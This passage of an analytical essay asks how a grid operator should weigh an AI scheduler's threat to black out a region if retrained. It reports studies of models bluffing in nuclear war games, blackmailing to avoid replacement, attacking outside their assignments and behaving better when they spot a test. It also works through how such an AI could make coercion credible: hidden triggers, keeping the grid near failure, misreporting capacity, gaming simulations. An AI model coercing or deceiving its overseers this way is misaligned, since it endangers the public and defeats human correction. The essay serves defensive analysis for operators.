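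The figure won't stay valid for long. AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested were ahead of that trend. AISI doesn't know whether the faster pace will last, and its estimates for the longest tasks depend on only six examples. Even so, an operator would need to review the AI's abilities more than once a year.

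### Payne's crisis games

An AI that is able to cause a blackout might still do nothing if the operator refuses its demand. Nobody has seen an AI black out a region to punish its operator, so suppose the operator initially puts the chance that such an AI would do it at 1%. Evidence about what AIs do after making threats is scarce, and much of it comes from a simulated nuclear crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had pairs of language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out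 nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

Bluffing can be measured because the models' announcements are separate from their actions. Payne gave each of the 30 options a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched its announcement | Went further | Did less |
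|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The averages don't show the difference between Claude's mild and extreme actions in the game. Its mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its most extreme actions went beyond what it had announced 60% of the time and never fell short of it. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude over small matters would have been unprepared for what it did later. So the grid operator shouldn't assume that years of accurate maintenance forecasts show how the AI would behave in a dispute over its own retraining.

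The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and held firm or escalated after the rest. The 27% figure doesn't measure how often the models carried out their threats. It also doesn't show that the threats caused the de-escalation, since the opponent might have de-escalated anyway. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, so the figure mostly reflects one model. GPT-5.2 regularly failed to back its threats with comparable action, and its opponents learned to discount them.

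That changed in games with a deadline. Excluding games against copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a game with a 20-turn limit, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's long record of restraint and wrote, "A clear-eyed reading says Alpha [GPT-5.2] is bluffing." GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

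Retraining gives the grid AI a deadline of this kind. If it behaved like GPT-5.2, a record of threats it had not carried out would be weak evidence of what it would do on the last night before retraining. But Payne acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Those with deadlines included one in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and another in which the enemy was trying to overthrow the government. A model might become more aggressive in those situations even with unlimited time.

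The rules also favoured aggression by giving territory to whichever side had escalated further. This may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. In his scenarios, Payne usually told the leaders that backing down would be disastrous, and a power-scheduling system wouldn't ordinarily have that reason to escalate.

A related objection is that the models were acting out the Cold War because the scenarios resembled it. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led, and that the three models behaved very differently under identical instructions. He adds that Cold War leaders avoided nuclear war, whereas some of these games reached it within a few turns. These are good arguments against the claim that the scenarios determined everything the models did, but they don't show that a model would do the same with real power stations, or to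 defend itself rather than an imaginary country.

Twenty-one games are also too few for firm percentages, as Payne says, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. Even in these games, only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. The operator might raise its estimate of willingness from 1% to 2%. The games are better evidence that its AI's past restraint may not last than of how likely the AI is to act.

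### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, the models were defending themselves. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account and told them to pursue a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. It also read that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told it to use this information, but the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the replacement.

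Most of the models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rates were much lower for Llama 4 Maverick (12%) and for o3 (9%) and o4-mini (1%), which were tested on a version of the scenario adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models.

This is the closest experimental match to the grid AI's message, since a system threatens somebody to avoid being replaced. But the experiment measured how often the models made threats and didn't test what they would do if the executive refused, so a 96% blackmail rate doesn't show how often a model would carry out its threats. As in the bluffing example, the operator would learn little from a threat that nearly every AI makes.

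Another of Anthropic's scenarios tested harmful action directly. The executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. This is more alarming than the blackmail, but the executive's death would have prevented the model's replacement. A blackout after a refusal would help the grid AI only if it also stopped the retraining. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an AI that could save itself by causing a blackout than about one that could only take revenge.

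Anthropic stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may have treated the scenarios as fiction and the compromising email as a cue for what should happen next in the story. Some evidence points against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it stated that it was being tested. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, and a model inclined to blackmail might also be more inclined to call the situation real. But it suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

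Later models have probably improved, but by less than their test scores suggest. Anthropic's retraining, described earlier, greatly reduced one model's failures on such tests, and the company found almost no blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. But Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed its internal representation of that suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

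A replication by Francesca Gomez, also from 2025, is more useful in practice. Using Anthropic's blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 runs, she found an average blackmail rate of 38.73%. The rate fell to 1.21% when the models could instead send their objection to an outside reviewer who was guaranteed to pause the decision and review it. The grid operator could offer a similar channel at little cost. It would also give an AI with a genuine warning about a failing transformer a way to raise it that nobody could mistake for a threat.

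On this evidence the operator might raise its estimate of willingness from 2% to 6%, then lower it to 5% for a recent model that has done well in tests. The differences between models matter more than either adjustment. With blackmail rates of 1% and 96% in such similar situations, an average over all AIs is a poor guide to any one of them. The operator should find out which model its scheduler uses and run the test on that model.

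### What AI agents did in 2026

The 2026 incidents at least partly avoid the problem of staging because AI agents affected real people and companies. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI, during its own cyber evaluation, found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them directed at real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

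In AISI's account, published in August, an agent pressured a software maintainer, someone who looks after a shared program and decides which changes to accept. Pressuring someone to change a decision is closer to what the grid AI is doing than breaking into a server is. The attack on Scott Shambaugh in February also involved an agent and a maintainer. These two cases show that agents can act against a person who blocks them. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents were refused in the same months and accepted it.

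Some researchers think it is a mistake to call these agents "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, described the Hugging Face attack as negligence. In their view, the agents were pursuing goals that people had set, and the incidents are weak evidence of whether an AI would act against its operator for reasons of its own.

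For an operator deciding whether to expect harm, this distinction matters less than it may seem, because people also gave the grid AI a goal, to keep the power on at low cost. If it has learned to treat retraining as an obstacle to that goal, it could resist being retrained without any wish to survive. But a difference between the cases favours Misra's side. The agents in 2026 broke rules to complete their tasks, whereas a week-long blackout would be a complete failure at the scheduler's task. An AI that cared only about its assigned job would have a reason to threaten a blackout but a strong reason not to cause one.

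How often agents exceed their authority depends heavily on the situation. *The Next Web* reported in September 2026 that AISI ran a fully simulated exercise in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were unrequested supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will later install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also gives results from a simulation of more ordinary work, in which Astra received 34 flags for relatively serious misconduct in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73.

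So Astra behaved worse than Sol in one setting and better in the other, and its own rate differed between the two by a factor of several hundred. Neither figure is a fair estimate for the operator's situation. The lower one is for ordinary work, and although scheduling power stations is ordinary work, retraining a system that has objected is not. The higher one comes from an exercise with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

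The real incidents deserve more weight than another staged test because they show that recent models sometimes harm outsiders without being asked. A cautious operator might double its estimate of willingness from 5% to 10%. An operator convinced by Misra's explanation could reasonably leave it at 5%, which would make the chance of a deliberate blackout 1% rather than 2%.

### How wrong the estimate could be

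Both parts of the estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Suppose the chance that the AI could cause a blackout is between 10% and 40%, and the chance that it would do so if able is between 2% and 30%. The chance of a deliberate blackout then ranges from 0.2% to 12%. It exceeds the 10% critical risk only if both figures are near the top of their ranges, so the operator can refuse without knowing either precisely.

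At these starting values, evidence that the AI is willing to cause a blackout could do more to change the decision than evidence that it is able to. If the operator became certain that the AI could black out the region, but still thought that only one able AI in ten would do so, the chance of a blackout would be 10%, exactly at the threshold. Certainty that the AI was willing would put the chance at 20%, even if the operator still gave it only a 20% chance of being able, and the operator should then give way. Evidence of willingness is also much harder to get from tests of other people's models.

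## Telling a costly signal from a cheap one

Asking an AI whether it is willing to cause a blackout doesn't help its operator judge the threat, because a serious AI and a bluffer would give the same answer. The operator needs a costly signal, which is an act that would make a bluffer lose more than a serious AI would. A threat accompanied by such an act is more credible than the same threat made in words alone.

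### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a government to send a costly signal. It can sink costs by spending money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example to mobilise troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, and the government avoids it if the other side gives way.

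The payoffs from the two-step game show the difference. Suppose that before the operator decides, the AI either gives up something it values at 8 or arranges to lose 8 if it backs down.

| Outcome | AI's payoff with no signal | After sinking a cost of 8 | After tying its hands with a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cancels retraining | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Operator refuses, AI does nothing | 0 | −8 | −8 |
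| Operator refuses, AI causes the blackout | −5 | −13 | −5 |

Sinking the cost lowers all three payoffs equally, so after a refusal the AI still does better by doing nothing. The sacrifice doesn't make it more willing to cause a blackout, and could only reveal existing willingness. Tying its hands changes what it would do, because backing down now gives it −8 and causing the blackout gives it −5. An AI that was bluffing would now carry out its threat.

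In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either sunk costs or audience costs. If a small sunk cost were enough to make the other side give way, bluffers would incur it too and the signal would stop working, so the cost has to be too high for bluffers. An audience cost has to be high enough that the sender would rather fight than back down. Fearon also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with audience costs, although this creates a greater risk of war.

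He admits that real bluffers don't always behave as the model predicts. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one reason. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. When Slantchev models both effects together, bluffing becomes possible again. The grid operator therefore shouldn't treat an expensive act as proof that the AI is serious.

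*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, arise in the future whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can offset them by carrying out the threat. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have made a war less costly for the United States.

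The grid AI could do something similar by ordering extra fuel for hospital generators. The fuel would reduce the harm from an outage but would be unnecessary if the power stayed on. If training has made the AI reluctant to hurt people, having the fuel in place would make the threat easier for it to carry out. The operator should check its own records for preparations like this, though an AI that expected a transformer to fail on its own might order the same fuel.

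People don't always respond to costly signals as the theory says they should. In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war after sending a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of ten. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for all four kinds of signal, but a cost of 2 did so only when the country could get the money back by fighting. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down no more often after seeing this. People who rely on intuition may therefore misjudge how much a signal is worth.

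### How far a signal should move the estimate

Suppose every AI in the grid AI's position would make the threat, so the message alone leaves the operator's estimate of the chance that the AI is serious at 2%. The AI then sends a costly signal that 60% of serious AIs would send, but only 10% of bluffers. Of 1,000 AIs, 20 are serious and 12 of those send the signal, as do 98 of the 980 bluffers. Of these 110 AIs, 12 are serious, so the operator's estimate rises to about 11%. This is just over the critical risk of 10%, so the operator should give way.

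A sacrifice is evidence of a serious threat only if it discourages bluffers more than serious AIs. If 60% of both groups would perform an act, the estimated probability that the AI is serious stays at 2%, however large the sacrifice. To raise that estimate to 10%, the act must be about 5.4 times as common among serious AIs as among bluffers.

Nobody could know these percentages precisely. If 12% of bluffers would send the signal instead of 10%, the estimate is about 9% and the operator should refuse. But a mistake this close to the threshold adds little to the expected loss. At 11%, refusing has an expected loss of 11 and giving way a loss of 10. A wrong assumption about the AI's promise could matter more. If a serious AI would break its promise half the time, the critical risk is 20%, and the signal isn't nearly strong enough to justify giving way.

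An AI that could have sent the signal and didn't is less likely to be serious. Of the 890 AIs that stay silent, only 8 (about 0.9%) are serious.

Evidence of willingness alone also can't raise the estimate above 20%, even if only willing AIs would send the signal, because the operator gives the AI a 20% chance of being able to cause the blackout. Eighty of the 980 bluffers are willing but unable. If they don't know that the protective relays would stop them, they will send a signal of resolve as readily as the serious AIs do. At the serious AIs' rate of 60%, 48 of them would send it, which is nearly half of the 98 bluffers in the example.

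A second signal of the same strength would raise the estimate from 11% to about 42% if it were independent of the first, which would be unusual. If the bluffers who made one sacrifice are also the most willing to make another, the operator learns much less from the second signal.

### What the AI could put at risk

An AI that makes a threat at all reveals that it is prepared to defy its operator. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that threats between states carry information for this reason, even when they are private and the threatener spends nothing. A state knows that changing how others see its intentions is dangerous, so it threatens only if it is sufficiently resolved.

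The grid AI also takes a risk by making the threat, since the operator may delete it or cut off its access. But a bluffer takes the same risk, because the operator doesn't yet know whether the AI is bluffing. The risk may discourage AIs that object only mildly to retraining. It does little to distinguish AIs that would cause a blackout from those that object just as strongly but can't or wouldn't cause one.

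Exposure may even harm a serious AI more than a bluffer that never had the means to carry out its threat, because the serious AI loses those means if the operator disconnects it from the power stations. An AI that could stop its retraining by causing a blackout might therefore do better to act without warning. In some versions of Trager's model, resolved states decline to communicate their resolve, and war follows.

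The earlier bluffing example assumed that serious AIs always make threats. If half of them acted without warning while all the bluffers made threats, only 10 of 990 threats would be real, or about 1%. The operator would be right to discount the threat, but 20 of the 1,000 AIs would still be prepared to black out their regions. An operator that refuses the demand because the threat looks weak should still take precautions before it starts the retraining.

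The AI could instead give up resources. This would separate serious AIs from bluffers only if serious AIs had more to gain from being believed. Suppose a bluffer gains 10 if the operator cancels the retraining and nothing if the operator refuses. A serious AI gains 40 from cancellation and 5 from causing the blackout after a refusal, so it gains 35 more if it is believed. The serious AI would then be willing to give up 20 to be believed, but the bluffer would not, because it could gain only 10.

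Now suppose the AI is serious because a blackout would also stop the retraining. It might gain 40 from cancellation and 35 from the blackout, so being believed is worth only 5 to it. The bluffer stands to gain 10 from being believed, so it would make any sacrifice the serious AI would make, and the operator couldn't use a sacrifice to tell that the threat is serious.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find a similar problem when they consider how the United States could convince rival countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, because it could attack later, so it would match any sunk cost that the restrained government was willing to accept.

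It is also hard to say what counts as a sacrifice for a power-scheduling system. It may control a computing budget, but retraining would make that budget much less useful to it. Giving up control of some power stations would be a larger sacrifice, but it would weaken the threat. The operator would also have to guess how strongly the AI's behaviour favours keeping the budget or the stations.

A signal can also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models assume the sender's intentions stay fixed, but a government's leaders can change or adopt different aims. A supplier's update can change an AI in the same way, so a sacrifice made by an earlier version is weak evidence about the version now in use.

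Reputation works better in principle, because an AI damages its reputation only if it backs down. Suppose the same model schedules power for ten utilities, and one copy tells all ten that it will cause a blackout if its operator retrains it. If the operator goes ahead and the copy does nothing, the other nine utilities will have less reason to believe similar threats from their own copies.

But this discourages bluffing only if the copy on this grid acts to protect the bargaining position of the other nine, and those nine stay in service long enough to use it. The ten utilities could remove the incentive by retraining all the copies at once. A political leader who backs down may also face angry voters, whereas the operators watching the AI would be relieved if it backed down.

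Patell and Guest have related doubts about states. They think American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and that a sufficiently powerful country might stop caring what others think of it. Evidence of audience costs in real crises is also thin. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

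### Automatic triggers

A serious AI would lose little by installing an automatic trigger, such as the breaker-tripping code described earlier, because it would have caused the blackout anyway, but a bluffer would risk a blackout it didn't want. A real trigger is therefore a costly signal. It also ties the AI's hands by removing the option of backing down.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more believable. They asked members of the British public and Members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warned NATO, the alliance that includes Britain and Estonia, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

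Everyone first read a vague version of the warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

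The explicit threats were more believable than the vague warning. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent effect, as the comparison between the two explicit threats shows.

| Study | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for crossing the line | Fear of accidental use |
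|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference: 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

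Differences in wording may explain part of the inconsistency. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two studies because a real system might well include an override. Removing it made the automated threat less distinct from the ordinary one.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

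If automation makes giving way easier to justify, it lowers the grid operator's cost of giving way and therefore the critical risk. But being less certain isn't a reason to give way in this calculation. If the average estimate is still 2%, however wide the range around it, the expected loss from refusing is still 2. A manager who wants to cancel the retraining because the trigger is unfamiliar should check whether the probability or the costs have changed.

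The studies also gave automation an advantage that the grid AI wouldn't have. All participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and those who read about the automated system learned that Russia had turned it on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about this could make such a threat less effective. The grid operator would have only the AI's claim that it had installed a trigger, and an AI that was bluffing could make the same claim.

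Governments have been reluctant to give up control in this way. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that they usually avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. He thinks they are more likely to sink costs, which can make a threat more believable without removing the option to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, worry that leaders might automate their nuclear weapons to gain credibility. Both views could be right, since a leader might see the advantage of automation and still decide it is too dangerous.

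An AI facing retraining could have less reason than a government to be cautious, because keeping its options open has little value if it expects to lose them soon. Reiter's argument therefore gives less reason to doubt an AI's claim to have automated a threat than a government's.

### Perimeter and the secret doomsday machine

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, and that nobody can switch off. The Soviet leader plans to announce it the following week, but before he does, an American general sends his bombers to attack. Strangelove, the American president's adviser, points out that a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone if its owner keeps it secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), an article about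 a real Soviet system called Perimeter, takes its title from his remark.

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if a nuclear attack killed the Soviet leadership. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone turned the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

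The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explains that a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile in its silo, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, forty minutes apart, but the test couldn't deter the Americans because it looked unremarkable and they didn't know what the system was.

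Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated Perimeter, contrasted this secrecy with American practice in an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009). The United States kept aircraft in the air around the clock, which he considered similar in effect to the Soviet system, and told the Soviet Union about them to deter an attack.

*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes several reasons Thompson gives for the Soviet silence about Perimeter. The Soviet authorities were generally secretive, and they feared that the United States would disable the system if it found out. They had also built it partly to deter themselves. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would be under less pressure to launch missiles on a warning that might be false. Perimeter could serve this purpose even if the Americans didn't know about it.

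The risk of having its trigger disabled would be a larger problem for the grid AI. Showing the trigger to the operator would make it believable, but the operator could then delete it. If the AI kept it hidden, the operator would have no more reason to believe in it than if the AI were bluffing. The AI would need to prove that the trigger existed without revealing where it was, or put it on equipment that the operator couldn't reach.

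Even an announcement might not have settled what Perimeter would do. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, wrote that a small team only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. Reiter says that Perimeter did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. The two accounts differ mainly over how much choice the people in the bunker had. If researchers still describe the system so differently decades later, a rival government would have struggled to verify a Soviet claim that nobody could stop it.

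The grid operator is better placed because it can search its own machines. Suppose the signal in the earlier example is the AI's claim to have installed a trigger, and 12 of the 110 AIs that make this claim are serious. If all 12 have installed a real trigger and a search would find three out of four of them, then 3 serious AIs and 98 bluffers would pass the search. An operator that finds nothing can therefore lower its estimate that the AI is serious from 11% to 3%. If it finds a trigger, it can remove it before starting the retraining.

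### Reading the AI's reasoning and watching its copies

The operator can also look for evidence beyond what the AI chose to send. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the operator can read it. If the AI's reasoning from the month before the threat includes a plan to trip breakers if the operator refuses its demand, that is much stronger evidence than anything in its message. The operator can also run a copy of the AI in a simulated crisis, refuse its demand, and see what it does.

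A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches a decision. In 2025 experiments, models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. Other research that year found that penalising a model for writing about its misbehaviour could teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. An operator that wants to use the AI's reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training it to make that reasoning look harmless.

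Simulations have a similar weakness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, as Anthropic's experiments suggested. Suppose the operator puts the chance that its AI is willing to cause a blackout at 10%, and an unwilling AI would always pass the test. If a willing AI had a 50% chance of recognising the simulation and behaving well, a pass would lower the operator's estimate to about 5%. If that chance were 90%, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 9%. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the AI recognised it every time for the same reason.

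After a threat, recognising a test could have the opposite effect. An AI that wants its operator to trust it has a reason to behave well in a test, but a bluffer that has just threatened a blackout has a reason to look dangerous. If it recognises the simulation, it can send another cheap signal by blacking out an imaginary region in the hope that the operator gives way. It could also send one by writing about its determination in reasoning that it expects the operator to read.

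Records from before the dispute are more useful than later ones because the AI had less reason to exaggerate its resolve then. The operator should keep them, along with a copy of the AI from that time to test in simulations. A simulation is harder to recognise if it uses recorded data from ordinary days on the grid, so that the copy receives the same kinds of input as it does at work. The simulation should also include a retraining deadline, since GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under deadlines in Payne's war games.

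The operator may need its supplier's help to go further. Studying a model's internal representations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A utility that rents the model over the internet won't have that access. The operator also has to make sure that the model it examines is the one running the grid. Patell and Guest warn that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so inspecting one version doesn't establish how a modified version will behave.

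## Judging a threat that leaves something to chance

An AI that would never choose to black out its region may still be willing to risk a blackout. If it takes that risk openly, the operator needs to know how likely a blackout is on each day of the dispute and how many days the dispute will last. The operator no longer has to guess whether the AI would deliberately cause a blackout if refused.

### Risking a disaster nobody would choose

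In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a threat that leaves something to chance, meaning one whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. He argues that people who make threats normally have to say that they will act, because saying that they may act admits that they still have a choice. The other side will then expect them to choose not to hurt themselves. A threat that leaves something to chance is the exception, and its uncertainty can come from accidents, third parties or a confused decision process.

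In one of his examples, two people are in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, even though neither wants to drown. The rocking has to put the boat in real danger to be convincing.

Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes two climbers roped together near a drop, an example that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. One climber can't get her way by threatening to jump, since she would die too. But she can move towards the edge, where a slip would take them both over. Schelling adds that this would frighten nobody if the footing were firm, the air were still and neither climber ever got dizzy. In the earlier book he compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper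 towards the chasm. The slope is uneven, so neither the person on it nor an onlooker can tell exactly how great the danger is.

*Arms and Influence* also describes a game of chess with an added outcome, a disaster that leaves both players worse off than an ordinary defeat would. At first the disaster happens automatically if one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Good players never let this happen, because whoever crosses first keeps the other out. Schelling then changes the rule so that the referee rolls a die on each turn that both pieces are across, and the disaster happens only if the die shows a one. A player can now cross after the opponent has done so and hope that the opponent retreats in time. If both pieces stay across, the chance of disaster is one in six on the first turn, 31% within two turns and 42% within three.

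The changed rule gives players a new way to apply pressure, since a player who would never accept certain disaster may accept a one-in-six chance of it. It also gives them some protection if they misjudge an opponent. Schelling points out that if a government threatens all-out war and the enemy can't or won't stop, the government has to fight or be exposed as a bluffer. If it has created only a one-in-twenty risk of war, the odds are nineteen to one that it avoids war.

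A threat that leaves something to chance is especially useful for compelling someone to act. Schelling observes that a compellent threat often means inflicting the punishment until the target acts, rather than promising to inflict it if the target doesn't. The threatener can't inflict a shared catastrophe a little at a time, but can impose a small risk of one every day.

### Keeping the grid close to failure

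The grid AI could do this by scheduling so little spare capacity that an ordinary fault, such as lightning striking a main line, might spread and black out the region for a week. It would tell the operator that it will keep the grid this way until the operator cancels the retraining. Weather and ageing equipment would then determine whether the blackout happens.

In the two-step game, the AI's threat failed because causing a blackout after a refusal gave it −5, while doing nothing gave it 0. If the AI instead creates a 2% chance of a blackout each day, its expected loss from another day of risk is 2% of 5, or 0.1. It gains 10 if the operator gives way, so it should hold out for another day if it sees more than about a 1% chance that the operator will give way that day. The operator would be right to ignore this AI's promise to cause a blackout, but should believe a threat to keep running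 the 2% daily risk.

If the risk of a blackout is 2% a day, the chance that the grid survives *n* days is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of a blackout in that time is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The operator can compare this with its critical risk, which is still 10%.

| How long the AI holds out | Chance of a blackout | Better choice for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.9% | Outwait the AI |
| 5 days | 9.6% | Outwait the AI, by a small margin |
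| 10 days | 18.3% | Cancel the retraining at once |

The operator is unlikely to know in advance how long the AI would hold out. Suppose the AI would give up after either three days or ten. If it is still holding out after three days, the operator should cancel, because the other seven days carry a 13.2% risk. But waiting the first three days has an expected loss of 5.9, and cancelling then loses another 10. Waiting is better than cancelling immediately only if the operator thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that the AI will give up after three days.

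Only the remaining days count in this comparison. An operator that got through the first five days of a ten-day dispute would face a further risk of 9.6% over the last five, so it should hold out. If it had known at the start that the AI would last ten days, it should have given way then.

The operator may also be able to end the danger on its own. If human schedulers could take over and restore the spare capacity within four days, the total risk would be 7.8%, however long the AI would have kept up the threat. How quickly people can take over may therefore matter more than anything the operator could learn about the AI's persistence.

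### What the risk has to be like

The AI can gain from such a threat only if the risk is real, visible to the operator, and partly outside the AI's control, and if the risk ends when the operator complies.

Schelling says that a government can't raise the risk of all-out war just by announcing that it was 2% ready for it yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping the situation under control. Likewise, the grid AI would have to change its schedules, and engineers could study the changes. If faults that would now spread across the region happen on average once every fifty days, the daily risk is 2%. This risk is much easier to estimate than the chance that an AI would carry out a promise to cause a blackout, because the estimate depends on maintenance records and weather instead of the AI's willingness.

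A few days without a blackout are weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Schelling compares this with Russian roulette, where surviving one turn doesn't show that the game is safe. If the operator's engineers initially thought the daily risk was equally likely to be 2% or zero, five days without a blackout should lower their probability that the danger is real from 50% to only 47%.

The risk has to be visible because an operator who doesn't know about a danger feels no pressure from it. The AI therefore has a reason to make the grid look more fragile than it is, for example by reporting that a power station is out of action when it could start within minutes. An operator who gets information about spare capacity only through the AI should check directly with staff at the stations.

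Schelling's ideal device, an imagined black box containing a roulette wheel, shows why the danger has to end when the demand is met. Once its owner turns it on, the wheel spins every day with a known chance of starting a war, and nothing can stop it until the target complies. The box is dangerous as soon as it is turned on, whereas an automatic trigger would act only if the target refused. If the daily risk is large, war may start before even a willing target can finish complying, which would defeat the box's purpose.

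Suppose the operator needs two days to wind down its training job, and the AI keeps up the risk until the job has stopped. At 2% a day, giving way has an expected loss of 14, with 10 from the cancellation and 4 from the risk over those two days. The critical risk is therefore 14%, and the operator should now outwait an AI that would last seven days. The AI could also make its threat so dangerous that the operator does better by refusing. At 70% a day, giving way has an expected loss of about 101, while refusing an AI that would last three days has an expected loss of about 97.

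### Whether a competent AI could lose control

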